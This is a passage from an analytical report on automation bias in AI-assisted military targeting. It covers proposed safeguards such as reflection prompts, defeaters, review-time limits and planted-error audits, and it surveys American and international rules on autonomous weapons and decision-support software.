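Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways of adding "epistemic friction", which makes it harder to accept an output without thinking. One is a reflection machine, which asks the user questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the data and which circumstances it may have overlooked. For a building on a target list, it might ask when someone last confirmed the building's use and what the analyst would expect to see if that use had changed.

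People may defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and does not supply facts. This seems too optimistic, because questions also direct attention. An analyst who has answered four questions may assume that any further problem would have prompted a fifth, and the safeguard would then cause an omission error.

They also concede that reflection machines do not suit decisions made within seconds, because the user needs at least a little time to reflect. Answering the questions may also become another formality. To prevent this, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user has written, but they acknowledge that a user and a language model may gradually adapt to each other until the exchange is superficial. They cite research suggesting that such prompts can strengthen critical thinking,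 but none of it tests reflection machines on military targeting.

A defeater is a signal that gives the user a reason to doubt a particular output. The idea comes from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who distinguish "undercutting" defeaters, which cast doubt on the data behind an output, from "rebutting" ones, which give evidence against the output itself. At Minab, an undercutting defeater could have warned that the satellite images were seven years old, and a rebutting one could have displayed the school's business listing. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the user contrary evidence.

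Some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026.

Too many warnings would overload users or teach them to ignore the warnings, as Jovchevski and colleagues admit. The table shows how much the burden on users depends on the rate of false alarms. It assumes 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, a defeater that detects nine of the ten, and ten minutes for a person to investigate each warning.

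| False alarms among the 990 correct targets | Total warnings | Share of warnings that are real | Time to investigate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 59 | 15% | about 10 hours |
| 30% | 306 | 3% | 51 hours |

Checking every target would take 167 hours, so even the worse defeater saves time, provided that people still take its warnings seriously when 97 in 100 are false. In both cases, one wrong target produces no warning, and reviewers who treat the absence of a warning as approval will miss it.

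Tesla's experience suggests that people can ignore warnings even when their own lives are at risk. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to install software that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later, and it was not yet clear how well the changes worked.

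### Time, second checks and audits

People check more or less carefully depending on what their organisation holds them accountable for. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance than when they were accountable only for the tracking part of the task or for nothing. A unit that judges its analysts by targets processed per hour may therefore get fast work that is not carefully checked. The experiment is among the better evidence for an organisational remedy, but Jovchevski and colleagues also cite older work by Tetlock and Boettger as a reason to be sceptical about accountability.

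Workload limits and minimum review times are meant to give people enough time to check the machine's output. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each takes 14 people working 12-hour shifts. Seven people would have to review half as many targets, spend five minutes on each, or take two days. However, a minimum review time does not ensure that analysts use the time well or have the evidence they need.

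A second reviewer adds most when they use different sources and have not seen the first reviewer's answer. Skitka's pairs, by contrast, shared a display. Independent review doubles the staff time but adds little delay if both reviewers work at the same time.

Operators with authority to refuse a target also need a procedure that makes refusal practical. If an operator must write a page to reject a target but only press a button to accept it, the procedure favours acceptance. A commander could instead ask for one sentence of evidence either way, which would take perhaps half a minute per target. This proposal is a reasonable inference from Jovchevski and colleagues' account of how organisations discourage disagreement, but an experiment would have to establish its effect. Differences between Army and Navy practice also suggest that official attitudes matter, but they do not isolate the effect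 of any one rule.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes exercises that test whether people catch an AI system's mistakes. Organisers put known errors among the system's normal outputs, record which ones operators catch, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. They must also count the good outputs that operators reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

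A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how often operators catch errors. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. If each planted case takes three minutes to check, the larger audit takes five hours.

The audit may overstate how well the unit catches errors. Operators who know about it may be more alert, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and adding them makes errors more common than in normal work. A false target that gets into a live system could also kill someone, so replayed data are safer to use than current operations. Still, the audit measures whether operators catch errors, which approval rates and trust questionnaires do not.

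### When checking could cost lives

The objection to these measures is that a force that stops to reflect while missiles approach could lose the people it is defending. According to NDTV, American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 argues that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

Whether to delay a strike to check the target depends on the case. Software might identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher when there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a lorry carrying five civilians. A five-minute check that catches 80 per cent of such mistakes would save an average of 0.4 civilian lives. If the delay raises by two percentage points the chance of a rocket attack that kills ten people, it adds an average of 0.2 deaths, and the check is worthwhile. If the launcher is about to fire and the delay raises that chance by ten points,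 it adds an average of one death, and waiting does more harm than good. The calculation counts every life equally, which a commander responsible for the soldiers under attack may find hard to accept.

The reply to the objection is therefore to match the check to the time available and the harm at stake. The table shows one possible way to do this.

| Decision | Time available | Checks that could fit |
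|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Seconds to a minute | A glance at one independent indicator; limits, tests and failure drills completed beforehand |
| Moving vehicle | Minutes, sometimes hours | A second analyst who watches the original video; automatic display of contrary evidence |
| Plan for moving troops | Hours | A comparison of the best options with weather, routes and known weaknesses of the software |
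| Fixed building | Days or more | Recent images, public sources, a recorded first judgement and an independent reviewer |

This reply works best for fixed buildings, where the check can happen long before the attack. It is weaker when nobody can predict how long a target will remain in view. It also depends on honest estimates of urgency, since a commander who sets an early deadline can make any check look too slow.

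### American rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in 2023. The directive requires weapon designs to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. Congress addressed exceptions to the policy in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which concerns notification of waivers and legal reviews.

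These duties apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but apparently not to separate software that recommends a target for a person to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would close much of the gap, but its effect on over-reliance would depend on whether reviewers tested the people as well as the software.

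On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations, which could help users of decision-support systems. It never mentions over-reliance, and it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which operators can have but not use.

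The revised targeting doctrine covers targeting in general, including decision support, and warns the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", NDTV reports. But human oversight does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, because an overseer can also accept whatever the software proposes. The doctrine also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which makes their vigilance more important.

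The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on "responsible AI" also cover decision tools, and encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the answers of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, but Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out the more basic weakness that the guidelines were issued as a memo and not as a department instruction.

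### International rules

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits. One stated aim is to reduce automation bias. The declaration, an American initiative that other states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not legally binding and sets no standard for showing that the training worked.

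An expert group under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been drafting text on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. They would generally not cover a targeting tool that leaves approval to a person, even if that person does very little.

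The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Russian procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, still considered the agreement a significant achievement.

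The previous review conference ended in much the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, and suggests negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not require consensus, though the main military powers might not join.

The table compares what these documents cover.

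| Document | Covers decision-support systems? | What it asks for | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Generally not, unless they are part of a weapon | Weapon designs that allow appropriate human judgement | In force; no update appears to be public |
| Responsible AI memo | Yes | Oversight, verification and monitoring | Guidance, not an instruction |
| American targeting doctrine | Yes | Caution about over-reliance on AI output | Official but unpublished |
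| Political Declaration | Yes | Training that reduces automation bias | Not legally binding |
| UN expert group's draft | Generally not | Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons | Talks to continue until 2028 |

The most developed controls apply to weapons that can act without a person, while software that advises a person is mostly subject to guidance, training and calls for caution. The law of war applies to every attack, and commanders must verify their targets whatever tools they use. But in the Minab strike, software recommended the target and people approved it, so even a binding treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not have applied.
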